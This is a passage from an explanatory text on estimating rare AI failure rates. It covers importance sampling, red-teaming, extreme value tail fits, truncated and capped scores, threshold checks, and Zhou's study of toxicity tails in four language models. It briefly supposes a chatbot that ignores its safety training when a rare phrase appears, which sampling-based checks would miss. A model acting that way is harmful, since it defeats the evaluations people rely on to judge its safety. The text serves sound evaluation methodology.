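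It is better to design the sampler so that it avoids large weights. Kim and colleagues draw a share λ of their inputs from the original distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. If the evaluator draws half of the 10,000 conversations from ordinary use and the other half only from long conversations, the largest weight is 2. The standard error is then 1.4 per 10,000, and the estimate is still correct on average.

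Mixing the models at every token gives much weaker protection against large weights. Angell and colleagues do this so that their sampler can produce any answer the original model can. But if the original model supplies half of the probability at each token, each token can multiply the weight by up to 2, so the limit for a 100-token answer is 2¹⁰⁰.

#### False alarms with large weights

A mistake by the judge can also get a very large weight. Suppose the original model gives a certain refusal 50% of the time and the less safe variant gives it 0.1% of the time. If the judge wrongly flags that refusal as a failure, that mistake gets a weight of 500. One such mistake in 1,000 samples would raise the estimated failure rate by 50 percentage points.

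People should therefore check the flagged outputs with the largest weights first. They shouldn't delete a real failure for having a large weight, which may mean that the original model produces this failure much more often than the sampler does. A separate random sample from the original distribution can help check the sampler. If it contains a kind of failure missing from the weighted sample, the weighted estimate is probably too low.

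### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail. It can find failures that a random sample would almost certainly miss, but the share of attempts that succeed isn't the system's failure rate in deployment.

Suppose a red team tries 1,000 prompts of a certain kind and 50 of them work. If the prompts work equally often for users, the same result implies 5 failures per 100,000 uses when one in 1,000 uses involves such a prompt, but only 5 per billion when one in ten million does.

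Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method if the evaluator can calculate the weights. To do this, the evaluator needs to know how likely the method was to produce each prompt and how likely that prompt is in deployment. Both probabilities are known when a program changes random tokens according to fixed rules, but usually neither is known when a person invents a prompt.

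Even without weights, an evaluator can use the prompts that work to decide which strata to create. If many of them use a long role-play, for example, the evaluator can search the deployment logs for similar conversations, measure how common they are, and test a random sample of them. This gives the stratum's failure rate and its share of deployment, the two numbers required for stratified sampling.

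## Estimating severities beyond the worst case observed

Counting can't distinguish between severities that no record has reached. If the worst of 10,000 records has a severity of 60, no record exceeds 70 or 700, so the rule of three gives the same upper limit for the rate of exceeding either one, about 3 per 10,000.

A graded severity score contains more information because it shows how quickly records become rarer as severity rises. Suppose 500 of the records score above 30, 50 above 40 and 5 above 50. If the number keeps falling tenfold with every 10 points, about 5 records per million will score above 70. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with this kind of extrapolation.

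Road safety researchers use it to estimate crash risk from near misses. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains that they measure how close each encounter came to a collision, for example in seconds, and extend the tail of those measurements to the point where the vehicles touch, because counting near misses doesn't give the probability of a crash. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) credits Songchitruksa and Tarko with using this method in 2006 for right-angle crashes at city junctions, without crash records.

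An AI evaluator needs a similar measure of closeness to failure. It could be a judge's severity score or the probability that an input elicits the failure. Angell and colleagues used this probability to forecast the worst of many unseen requests.

Fitting a familiar curve to all the scores usually estimates extreme severities poorly, because the ordinary records mostly determine the fit. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* (AidanGoth, 2023) gives the example of human height, which follows a normal distribution only within two or three standard deviations of the mean. A normal curve therefore underestimates how extreme the tallest and shortest people are. A fit for extreme severities should use only the high scores.

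### The two main theorems

Let F(z) be the probability that one record has a severity of at most z. If n records are independent, the probability that the worst of them is at most z is F(z)ⁿ. This formula is exact, but a small error in F can change the result greatly when n is large. For a million records, changing F(z) from 0.999999 to 0.999998 lowers the result from 37% to 14%.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem avoids the need to know F. It states that if the worst of n records settles into a stable distribution as n grows, after suitable shifting and rescaling, that distribution must have the form

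G(z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − b)/a]^(−1/ξ))

Here b sets the location, a sets the scale, and ξ is the shape parameter. The theorem describes the limiting distribution of the worst record, much as the central limit theorem does for averages. *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* (Coles, 2001) traces it to work by Fisher and Tippett in 1928 and Gnedenko in 1943.

To use this theorem directly, an evaluator would split the records into blocks and keep only the worst score in each. With 100 blocks of 100 records, that leaves 100 scores out of 10,000. The method discards useful data, because the second-worst score in one block may be higher than the worst in another.

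The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem makes it possible to use every score above a high threshold u. These scores are the exceedances. If X is the severity of a record, the theorem states that for a high enough threshold

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalized Pareto distribution. It has a scale σ, which depends on the threshold, and the same shape ξ as the distribution of the worst record. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. The original papers are *Residual life time at great age* (De Haan and Balkema, 1974) and *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* (Pickands, 1975). Pickands notes that the condition this result requires holds for all common continuous distributions.

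The second theorem follows from the first in a few steps. If F(z)ⁿ is close to G(z), then n × log F(z) is close to log G(z). For a high severity, F(z) is close to 1, and log F(z) is then almost equal to −(1 − F(z)). The share of records above z is therefore about

(1/n) × [1 + ξ(z − b)/a]^(−1/ξ)

Dividing the share above u + y by the share above u cancels n and gives the generalized Pareto formula, with σ = a + ξ(u − b).

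The sign of the shape parameter determines what can happen beyond the data:

- If ξ is negative, severity has an upper limit at σ/|ξ| above the threshold.
- If ξ is zero, there is no limit, and each further step of a given size cuts the probability by the same factor.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. For very high severities, doubling the severity divides the probability by about 2^(1/ξ).

### Fitting the tail above a threshold

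The peaks-over-threshold method applies the second theorem to data. The evaluator chooses a threshold. The formula may not fit if the threshold is too low, but raising it too far leaves few exceedances. Coles recommends the lowest threshold at which the formula fits reasonably well. The evaluator can judge the fit partly by checking whether nearby thresholds give similar results.

The evaluator then subtracts the threshold from each of the k scores above it, which gives the excesses y₁ to yₖ. Maximum likelihood finds the scale and shape that make these excesses most probable. For ξ other than zero, this means maximizing

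−k log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ)

Statistical software finds the scale and shape by numerical search, because no formula gives them directly. The evaluator can then use the fitted values to calculate three quantities. Let q be the share of all records above the threshold.

The probability that a record has a severity above x is

P(X > x) = q × [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

If a failure means a severity above x, this is the failure rate. Solving the same equation for x gives the one-in-n level:

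xₙ = u + (σ/ξ) × [(nq)^ξ − 1]

When ξ is zero, this becomes u + σ log(nq). The expected shortfall for the worst one in n records is the one-in-n level plus the average amount by which records exceed it, as Albrecher and Beirlant (2025) explain in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*. For the generalized Pareto distribution,

expected shortfall = xₙ + [σ + ξ(xₙ − u)] / (1 − ξ)

This formula works only if ξ is below 1. If ξ is 1 or higher, the average is infinite, because very rare records are severe enough to dominate it. Albrecher and Beirlant report an estimated ξ between 0.8 and 1.1 for large marine liability claims, so it isn't clear that the average claim is finite.

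#### A rainfall example

Coles applies the method to 48 years of daily rainfall. Of 17,531 days, 152 had more than 30 mm of rain. The fit gives a scale of 7.44 and a shape of 0.184. The 100-year level, which is the one-in-36,500 level for daily data, is 106.3 mm.

The usual 95% interval for that level runs from 65.6 to 147.0 mm. Its lower end isn't believable, because rainfall had already exceeded 65.6 mm six times in 48 years. The interval is symmetric even though the data rule out low values much more firmly than high ones.

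Coles therefore prefers the profile likelihood. For each possible value of the 100-year level, this method finds the scale and shape that best fit the data among those that give that level. The interval, from 81.6 to 185.7 mm, contains every value for which this fit is nearly as good as the best fit overall.

### A worked example with 10,000 records

Suppose a judge gives each of the 10,000 invented conversations a severity score with no upper limit. The evaluator sets the threshold at the 95th percentile, so 500 scores lie above it and q is 0.05. The fitted scale is 1. The table shows how the results depend on the shape, with all severities measured from the threshold.

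| | Shape −0.2 | Shape 0 | Shape 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-100 level | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| One-in-10,000 level | 3.6 | 6.2 | 12.3 |
| One-in-a-million level | 4.4 | 10.8 | 38.5 |
| Expected shortfall, worst one in a million | 4.5 | 11.8 | 49.4 |
| Chance of exceeding 20 | 0 | about 1 in 10 billion | 16 in a million |

For an exponential tail, the one-in-a-million level is log(1,000,000 × 0.05), or 10.8. For a shape parameter of 0.2, it is (50,000^0.2 − 1)/0.2, or 38.5. For a shape parameter of −0.2, severity can't exceed the threshold by more than 5.

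The three tails are similar where most exceedances lie. They differ by only about half a unit at the one-in-100 level, but by a factor of almost nine at the one-in-a-million level. The highest few scores therefore strongly influence the extrapolation.

The standard error of the shape is about (1 + ξ)/√k in large samples, a result that Zhou takes from earlier work by Smith. With a shape of 0.2 and 500 exceedances, the standard error is 1.2/22.4, or 0.054, so the 95% interval for the shape runs from about 0.09 to 0.31.

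The intervals for the other quantities are much wider. The intervals below use the profile likelihood for an ideal sample that closely follows the fitted curve, and treat q as known.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One-in-a-million level | 38.5 | 22 to 86 |
| Chance of exceeding 20, per million | 16 | 2 to 75 |
| Expected shortfall, worst one in a million | 49 | 26 to 126 |

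The usual symmetric interval for the one-in-a-million level would run from 12 to 65. Its lower end is no higher than the one-in-10,000 level, a severity the sample has a good chance of containing. As in the rainfall example, the profile likelihood gives a more believable range.

Even these intervals are too narrow if the formula stops fitting somewhere beyond the data. Coles warns that they should be treated as lower bounds on the uncertainty, because nobody can check the formula at severities that haven't occurred. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) found a similar problem within the observed data on near misses recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars. It reports reasonably precise estimates overall, but some severe near misses fell outside the estimated intervals.

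Despite the wide intervals, the fit is more informative than counting. If none of the 10,000 records is more than 20 above the threshold, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 300 failures per million. The fit with a shape of 0.2 lowers that limit to about 75 per million, provided the tail continues in the same way.

### Deleting the worst 0.5% of records

Suppose the true tail is exponential with a scale of 1, and someone deletes the worst 0.5% of records as outliers before the evaluator fits the tail. This removes 50 of the 500 exceedances. In this tail, one exceedance in ten lies more than log(10), or about 2.3, above the threshold, so the highest of the remaining 450 scores is only about 2.3 above it.

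The evaluator now fits a generalized Pareto distribution to those 450 scores. In a large sample, maximum likelihood would give roughly these results:

| | True tail | Fit after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0 | −0.41 |
| Scale | 1 | 1.07 |
| Upper limit above the threshold | None | 2.6 |
| One-in-a-million level above the threshold | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| Records more than 5 above the threshold, per million | 337 | 0 |

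The fitted tail ends just beyond the highest remaining score, so an evaluator would conclude that severities more than 2.6 above the threshold are impossible. But if the system handles a million conversations a day, about 337 of them will have severities more than 5 above the threshold.

The calculated uncertainty does not reveal the error. The standard error formula gives the shape a 95% interval of about −0.47 to −0.36, which is narrower than the interval in the previous example and excludes the true value of zero.

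Trimming the top scores distorts estimates of extreme severities far more than it distorts an average. Deleting these 50 records lowers the average excess among the exceedances by 26%, from 1 to 0.74, but lowers the one-in-a-million level by 76%.

#### Why the fitted tail ends near the cut

Statisticians call a tail with everything above some point missing a truncated tail. Let S(y) be the probability that an exceedance is more than y above the threshold before truncation, and let c be the distance from the threshold to the cut. After truncation, the probability becomes

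[S(y) − S(c)] / [1 − S(c)]

for y between 0 and c. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens (2016) use this formula in *Fitting tails affected by truncation*, with the generalized Pareto distribution for S. In the example, S(c) is 0.1. The share of exceedances more than 1 above the threshold falls from 37% to 30%, and the share more than 2.3 above it falls from 10% to zero.

An ordinary generalized Pareto distribution has a finite maximum severity only if its shape parameter is negative, so fitting one by maximum likelihood to data that end abruptly gives a negative shape.

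Raising the threshold makes the problem worse. When the threshold is close to the cut, an exponential tail falls only slightly between them, so the scores there are almost evenly spread, which corresponds to a shape of −1. Beirlant and colleagues found in simulations that the usual estimates of the shape tend to −1 as the threshold approaches the highest remaining score, even when the original tail was heavy.

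Zou, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017) study heavy-tailed data with deleted extremes in *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values*. They use the Hill estimator, which estimates a positive shape parameter by averaging the logarithms of the k highest scores and subtracting the logarithm of the next highest. In complete data, the estimate usually stays roughly level over some range of k.

When Zou and colleagues deleted the 100 highest of 1,000 simulated values, the estimate instead rose smoothly as k increased and never levelled off. By their formula, an estimate made without the top 100 values averages only 31% of the true shape if it uses the next 100 values, and 64% if it uses the next 500.

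The researchers noticed the same smooth rise in the follower counts of 76 million Google+ users, so they asked whether someone had left the most-followed users out of the data. An evaluator who receives a dataset without a record of how it was cleaned could also look for this pattern.

### Detecting and correcting a truncated tail

Beirlant and colleagues provide a formal test for truncation. The evaluator first fits the truncated formula to estimate the tail's scale and shape before truncation, then uses those estimates to calculate the probability that an exceedance is above the highest score in the data. Multiplying this probability by the number of exceedances gives roughly the number of records that would lie above the highest score without truncation.

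The test rejects an untruncated tail at the 5% level if this number is more than log(20), or about 3, as in the rule of three. In the example, if the fit recovers the right scale and shape, the number is 450 × 0.1 = 45, which would leave almost no doubt that the top of the tail is missing.

Smaller deletions are harder to detect. Beirlant and colleagues simulated samples of 500 from several distributions. When the top 1% of an exponential distribution was missing, the test detected the deletion at the 5% significance level in most samples but failed to detect it in many others.

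The same fit can estimate how much of the distribution is missing and what the tail looked like before truncation. For example, diamond recovery can miss large stones, which end up in the mine's waste, and mining companies want to know whether searching the waste again would pay. For one set of diamond sizes, Beirlant and colleagues estimated that the shape was about 0.5 before truncation, that about 2% of the original distribution was missing from the top, and that 1% of the original stones were larger than 120 carats.

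This correction is a poor substitute for restoring deleted records, because it estimates the shape of the tail from the remaining scores, and the deleted scores were the most informative. The estimates also vary a lot when the evaluator uses only the highest few scores.

The test can't show why a tail stops. Beirlant and colleagues also found truncation in the magnitudes of earthquakes caused by gas extraction near Groningen in the Netherlands, where geologists expect a physical maximum. Beirlant and colleagues estimated this maximum magnitude at about 3.75. Using data from 1980 to 2013, Albrecher and Beirlant similarly estimated that the limit for annual flood losses in Germany is 0.28% of the value of all buildings.

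An evaluator should build a limit into the forecast only if it also exists in deployment, as Bing's five-turn limit did.

#### Capped scores

Capping values does less damage than deleting them if the evaluator knows which records reached the cap. Insurers often have such data, because some claims are still open when they analyse them, and the amount paid so far is only a lower bound on the final cost. These values are censored, like the conversations in the survival analysis described earlier.

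Suppose the 50 worst records in the example are still in the data, but each has a score of 2.3 because the scale stopped there. For an exponential tail, the maximum likelihood estimate of the scale is the total of all excesses divided by the number of uncapped ones:

(335 + 115) / 450 = 1.00

The 450 uncapped records total 335, and the 50 capped ones total 115. The estimate is correct. Treating the capped scores as exact would give 450/500, or 0.90, and deleting them would give 335/450, or 0.74.

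In a generalized Pareto fit, each capped record's contribution to the likelihood is the probability of exceeding the cap, instead of the probability density at the cap. This lets an evaluator include an agent run that stopped at a length limit without guessing how long it would have continued.

### What the method needs

The score has to distinguish bad outputs from worse ones. A yes/no score has no tail to extend, and a five-point scale has almost none. A score between 0 and 1 can also fail if many harmful outputs get nearly the same score. In Zhou's study, the toxicity classifier gave scores between 0.995 and 0.998 to a violent threat in a story, an angry complaint about a football club and a quoted argument on a bus.

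Scores that pile up below 1 look like a truncated tail. For Mistral-Nemo's worst 1% of replies, the fitted shape parameter was −1.01. Zhou transformed each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which spreads out scores close to 1, and the shape parameter became −0.18. Such a transformation can't restore differences the classifier never measured. The extrapolated levels are also on the transformed scale.

As in splitting, the score should rise as behaviour gets closer to the failure that the evaluator wants to predict. Both Coles and *Road safety of passing maneuvers* note that extrapolation assumes the process is smooth enough for observed levels to predict unobserved ones. Scores for rude language may have a smooth tail from mild to severe insults, but they can't predict how often an agent will delete a database.

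The data must contain enough exceedances to estimate the shape. Halving the standard error of the shape estimate takes four times as many exceedances, so narrowing the interval in the worked example from about ±0.1 to ±0.05 would take about 2,000, or 40,000 records at the same threshold.

The exceedances should be roughly independent. Coles shows that large daily moves in the Dow Jones share index cluster, which casts doubt on a simple fit. A safety evaluator can keep only the highest score from each conversation, much like counting only first failures. The forecast is then per conversation rather than per reply. The Waymo study similarly used only the closest moment of each encounter between two vehicles.

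Finally, the estimate holds only if the population stays the same. Coles notes that a 1,000-year sea level means little if the climate changes, and that it is more realistic to call it a level with a low probability each year under current conditions. A one-in-a-million severity for a chatbot likewise applies only to the tested version and the kinds of use in the sample.

Estimates that mix different kinds of use can be misleading even when the population is stable. Suppose 490 of the 500 exceedances come from short conversations, whose tail is exponential with a scale of 1. The other 10 come from long conversations, whose tail is exponential with a scale of 3. Long conversations then make up 2% of the exceedances but 94% of the records more than 10 above the threshold.

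An exponential fit to all 500 exceedances would put the one-in-a-million level at about 11 above the threshold, but the true level is about 21. Fitting the two groups separately would solve this, but 10 exceedances are too few to fit a tail. The evaluator would therefore need a stratified sample with more long conversations.

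## Testing whether a tail fit can be trusted

Maximum likelihood gives a scale and a shape for almost any set of exceedances, even one that mixes two kinds of conversation or is missing its worst records. An evaluator therefore needs to check the fit before using it to predict unobserved severities.

### Mean-excess plots

The mean excess at a level v is the average amount by which the records above v exceed it. If the generalized Pareto distribution holds above a threshold u and the shape is below 1, then

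mean excess at v = [σ + ξ(v − u)] / (1 − ξ)

This is a straight line when plotted against v. The line rises for a heavy tail, stays flat for an exponential tail and falls for a bounded tail. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) advises choosing the lowest threshold above which the plot looks straight, and notes that this takes subjective judgement.

The table shows the mean excess for three tails with a scale of 1. The last column shows it after the worst 0.5% of records were deleted, as in the earlier example.

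| Distance above the threshold | Exponential tail | Heavy tail (shape 0.2) | Exponential tail after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.14 |

Deleting records turns a flat line into a falling one. A score with a real maximum would also produce a falling line, so seeing one is a reason to ask about data cleaning, but it doesn't prove that records are missing.

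The right-hand end of the plot depends on very few records. In the earlier mixture of short and long conversations, the mean excess should rise from 1.04 at the threshold to 1.7 at 5 above it. That rise would reveal the mixture, but only about five of the 500 exceedances lie that far out.

The mean excess plot also fails for the heaviest tails, because the mean excess is infinite when the shape parameter is 1 or more. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) describes the plot as having limited value for heavy tails and proposes one that doesn't need a finite mean.

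### Stability across thresholds

If the formula holds above one threshold, it also holds above every higher one, with the same shape ξ. The evaluator can therefore refit the tail at a series of thresholds and plot ξ with its confidence interval. The scale σ changes with the threshold u, but σ − ξu should stay constant.

Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, reviewed more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold and found none entirely satisfactory. In most data the tail begins gradually, so there is no correct threshold to find. They applied the methods to summer rainfall in Padova, Italy, from 1878 to 2016. Four of the thresholds chosen by different methods gave these results:

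| Threshold (mm) | Exceedances | Shape | 100-year level (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6 | 663 | 0.08 | 109.5 |
| 22.5 | 332 | 0.12 | 114.8 |
| 37.9 | 100 | 0.24 | 124.6 |
| 53.1 | 34 | 0.09 | 117.4 |

The shape parameter varies threefold, but the 100-year level varies by only 14%. Belzile and Davison recommend checking the stability of the quantity that matters, usually a high quantile, rather than the shape parameter.

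The agreement is less reassuring for a long extrapolation. The data cover 139 summers, so a 100-year level lies within the range of the record, but the fits at thresholds of 13.6 mm and 37.9 mm imply 10,000-year levels of roughly 220 mm and 400 mm. An evaluator should therefore compare fits from different thresholds at the probability being forecast, such as one in a million.

A flat plot can also be misleading, because estimates at neighbouring thresholds use mostly the same records and so tend to agree whether or not the formula fits. In Padova, one automatic version of the mean-excess method chose the lowest candidate threshold, even though its fitted line lay below every point of the plot above 40 mm.

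### Goodness of fit and sample size

A quantile-quantile plot compares the sorted exceedances with the values the fitted distribution predicts. If the highest points lie far from the diagonal, the distribution fits badly in the extreme tail, where accuracy matters most. The Anderson–Darling test summarizes the disagreement between data and fit as a single number, and a p-value below 0.05 usually means rejecting the fit.

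Belzile and Davison note that the standard tables for this test are valid only for unrounded data. Many judges give whole-number scores or round to two decimals, which creates ties. An evaluator can account for the rounding by treating each score as an interval, so that a score of 7 means any value from 6.5 to 7.5.

With few exceedances, many different curves fit the data well enough to pass the test, so passing doesn't show that the estimated shape is accurate. Belzile and Davison suggest having at least about 20 exceedances to fit the formula at all, but comparing two systems requires far more.

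Zhou gives a formula for the number of exceedances k needed from each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in shape, using a 5% significance level:

k ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / d²

For shapes near zero and a threshold at the 95th percentile, this gives:

| Difference in shape | Exceedances per model | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
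| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

Heavier tails need more. If both shapes are about 0.9, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 5,700 exceedances per model.

### Refitting without the largest records

The evaluator should also refit the tail once for each of the largest records, leaving out only that record, to see how much the forecast depends on it.

The earlier fit had 500 exceedances, a scale of 1 and a shape of 0.2. In a sample that closely follows the fitted curve, the highest score is about 15 above the threshold. Removing that score lowers the shape to about 0.17 and the one-in-a-million level from 38.5 to about 31. Removing a score from the middle of the exceedances barely changes either number.

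A large change is a reason to have someone read the record before anyone relies on the forecast, because one false alarm by the judge could otherwise account for a fifth of the predicted severity. The change doesn't justify leaving the record out, since the highest scores naturally contain the most information about the tail.

### Predicting held-out extremes

A more direct check is to fit the tail to part of the data and predict the extremes in the rest. Suppose an evaluator fits the tail to 2,000 records and holds back 8,000. About eight of the held-out records should exceed the predicted one-in-1,000 level, and finding 20 would suggest that this level is too low. Only about one should exceed the predicted one-in-8,000 level, so finding none or two would be weak evidence about the fit.

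Angell and colleagues ran this kind of check on 7,725 queries, 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. They used 30% of the queries to predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable at several levels of harmfulness. This supports forecasts for a set about twice as large as the evaluation, but it is weak evidence about a deployment a thousand times larger.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* uses a similar split during training, with a small set to fit the tail and a large one to simulate deployment. It warns that if training lowers every risk score by the same factor, the tail's shape doesn't change, so the forecast may still be too low for the worst case.

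Holding out one record at a time makes better use of a small sample. For each candidate threshold, the analyst fits the model without one record and calculates how probable that record is under the fitted model. Belzile and Davison found in simulations that this method gave reasonably good estimates of high quantiles, but that the selected thresholds varied a lot from sample to sample.

A random split cannot detect cleaning that happened before the split. If someone deleted the worst 0.5% of records, those records are missing from both parts, so a fit to one part will predict the other very well. The held-out records need to come from the original, uncleaned data or from a later period of real use.

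### Zhou's test on toxicity scores

Zhou's comparison of tail shapes in four language models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo) shows how several of these checks work on language model data. The models replied to 30,000 prompts from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection, and the Detoxify classifier scored the replies.

Zhou fixed the rules before these runs. A comparison between two models counted only if it met five conditions:

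- their mean scores were practically equal;
- their expected shortfalls for the worst 10% of replies were practically equal;
- each model had at least 500 exceedances;
- the Anderson–Darling test didn't reject either fit;
- neither shape moved by 0.05 or more when the threshold moved two percentile points up or down.

Zhou would then report a difference only if the confidence intervals for the two shapes didn't overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10. In simulations with 1,500 exceedances per model, this rule detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials and a true difference of 0.10 in less than half. When there was no difference, it gave a false alarm in at most 4% of trials.

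#### A difference that came from a small sample

In the 2,000-prompt pilot, the estimated shape for Qwen was 0.69 without added noise and 0.97 with a moderate amount, a difference of 0.28. Every fit passed the Anderson–Darling test, with p-values from 0.61 to 0.86. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference shrank to 0.009.

The pilot had only 100 exceedances per condition. With shape parameters this high, the standard error of the difference is about 0.26, so chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.28.

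#### A heavy tail that came from a capped score

On the original scale from 0 to 1, with a threshold at the 95th percentile, the estimated shape parameters for the four models were between 0.91 and 1.21. Values that high indicate an extremely heavy tail, which a score capped at 1 can't have. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the fit for three models, and Qwen passed with a p-value of 0.08.

At a higher threshold, the cap had the opposite effect. Among Mistral-Nemo's worst 1% of replies, 14% scored above 0.9, and this crowding just below the cap produced the shape of −1.01 mentioned earlier.

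After Zhou converted the scores to the logit scale, the tails no longer looked heavy, and every model passed the fit test at the 99th percentile, with shape parameters between −0.18 and 0.00.

Part of this change would happen with any similar conversion. For small scores, the logit is almost the same as the logarithm, and taking logarithms turns a Pareto tail into an exponential one. A shape near zero on the logit scale therefore describes the converted scores and doesn't show that the harm behind them has a light tail.

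#### A difference that appeared at one threshold

Zhou then compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 and their intervals didn't overlap. An evaluator who had tried only that threshold could have reported the difference as real.

The stability condition ruled it out because Qwen's estimated shape varied between thresholds with a standard deviation of 0.17, more than the difference. The 97th percentile happened to give an unusually high value. No pair met all the conditions at any threshold.

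#### What the negative result covers

Zhou found no reliable difference in tail shape, but the test was unlikely to detect a moderate one. At the 99th percentile, which was used for the main result, only one pair of models, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, had means and expected shortfalls close enough to compare. Their tail shapes differed by 0.095, just below the required 0.10.

That threshold also leaves only about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the 500 that Zhou's rules require. By Zhou's formula, 300 exceedances give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.23 or more. The stability condition can't fully apply either, because no threshold lies two percentile points above the 99th.

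Zhou acknowledges choosing both the logit scale and the 99th percentile after seeing the data. These choices made a positive result less likely, so they don't undermine the rejection of the false alarms. Zhou warns that making such choices after seeing the data could help someone manufacture a positive result elsewhere.

The study covers one collection of prompts and four fairly small models. Zhou also rescored the replies by how improbable their wording was under Qwen2.5-3B, one of the four models. With these scores, the fit test rejected the formula for every model. The highest scores came from unusual text such as program code and website boilerplate, so this tail mixed different kinds of text.

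The study tested whether tail shape adds information when comparing models. It did not test whether a fitted tail can predict the worst outputs of one model, so it doesn't show that extreme value methods are useless for language models, and Zhou doesn't claim that they are. The protocol has not yet confirmed a real difference on language model data, so the evidence that it can recognise one comes from simulations.

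### CLEVER and the limits of sampling

None of these checks can detect the problem at the center of an older dispute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, a score for how well an image classifier resists adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make it fail. Researchers usually measured resistance by attacking the classifier, but even if one attack fails, another might work.

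CLEVER instead estimates how fast the classifier's output can change near a given image. If the correct label leads by 6 points and the lead can't shrink by more than 2 points per unit of change to the image, no change smaller than 3 units can alter the label. The method measures the rate of change at random points around the image, then uses extreme value theory to estimate the maximum rate.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The paper's counterexample is a classifier that first rounds every input value to one of 255 levels. The rounding hardly changes the classifier's behaviour, but it makes the output flat almost everywhere, with jumps between levels. Random points nearly always land on the flat parts, where the rate of change is zero, so CLEVER rates a fragile classifier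 as extremely robust.

CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, but Goodfellow showed that replacing each jump with a very steep ramp satisfies the theory's assumptions and causes the same error. If the ramps covered one-millionth of the range of a single input value, 1,000 random points would have a 0.1% chance of hitting one, so the user would get a good score with no warning.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, responded with a version that can handle such input transformations by replacing the flat rate of change with a useful approximation. They demonstrated it on a large image classifier. The new version answers the rounding example, but the user has to know which part of the system causes the problem. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might work when the user knows this, and the objection about unnoticed failures remains.

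The same thing can happen in a safety evaluation. Suppose a chatbot's severity scores follow a smooth tail except when a rare phrase makes it ignore its safety training. If no sampled conversation contains the phrase, the plots will be straight, the fit test will pass and the held-out predictions will be good. An extreme value forecast is therefore an estimate for the kinds of behaviour in the sample, not a guaranteed upper limit. Red-teamers can look for behaviours the sample missed.

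### Using robust fits to find influential records

The largest records can also contain errors, so an analyst might fit the tail with a robust method that limits the influence of those records. In *Extremes and robustness*, Dell'Aquila and Embrechts (2006) asked whether this contradicts the purpose of extreme value analysis, and concluded that it doesn't if the analyst uses the robust fit to learn about the data.

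Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters at which the records' influences add up to zero. In a generalized Pareto fit, nothing limits the influence of one very large record. Dell'Aquila and Embrechts use a method that gives each record a weight

w = min(1, c / size of the record's influence)

and adjusts the equations so that the estimates are still correct when the model is true. Most records keep a weight of 1. Those that pull hardest on the fit get less, and a smaller c means a stricter limit. The weights give the analyst a list of the records that drive the result.

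They applied this to 2,156 Danish fire insurance losses from 1980 to 1990, of which 109 exceeded 10 million kroner.

| | Maximum likelihood | Robust fit |
|---|---|---|
| Shape (standard error) | 0.50 (0.13) | 0.37 (0.11) |
| Scale (standard error) | 6.98 (1.17) | 7.28 (1.16) |
| One-in-10,000 loss, million kroner | about 310 | about 190 |

The last row is calculated from the fitted values and the share of losses above the threshold. The two curves are similar for most of the data, but the robust fit gives very little weight to some of the largest losses, which lowers the estimate of the one-in-10,000 loss by about 40%.

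Dell'Aquila and Embrechts think the analyst has to decide how to treat those losses using knowledge of the data, and state the choice openly. They don't say that the lower figure is right, and they consider it legitimate to insist that a model fit the most extreme losses well.

Robust fits can leave the weight of the largest records unchanged. In one simulation, 95% of the values came from a skewed distribution with a long upper tail and 5% from a narrow cluster at the low end. The robust method reduced the weight of the low cluster but not of the highest values, because the highest values fitted the pattern of the majority.

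This reliance on the majority is a problem when estimating rare failures. In another simulation, Dell'Aquila and Embrechts added a few much larger values to a Pareto sample, and a contamination of less than 1% was enough to make the robust estimates more accurate. They measured accuracy against the original distribution, without the added values. In the invented evaluation, the unusual 1% are real long conversations, so the same method would accurately describe a population that leaves out conversations the evaluation should include.

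### How US flood guidance treats high and low values

Flood engineers have to estimate rare floods from short records, and they treat the lowest and highest values in the data differently. The US government asks its agencies to follow USGS's *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency*, known as Bulletin 17C, when planning water projects.

The *Guidelines* tell analysts to keep every extraordinary flood, but to check how its size was estimated, look for errors and examine how strongly it affects the fitted curve. In June 1965, a flood on Plum Creek in Colorado reached 154,000 cubic feet per second, about 35 times the next largest in the station's record, so an outlier rule would have flagged it.

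Analysts instead looked for evidence from before the station existed. Historical and geological records suggest that the flood may have been the largest in more than 900 years, not just in the 48 years of measurements. Using the longer period makes such a flood look rarer without removing it from the data or changing its size.

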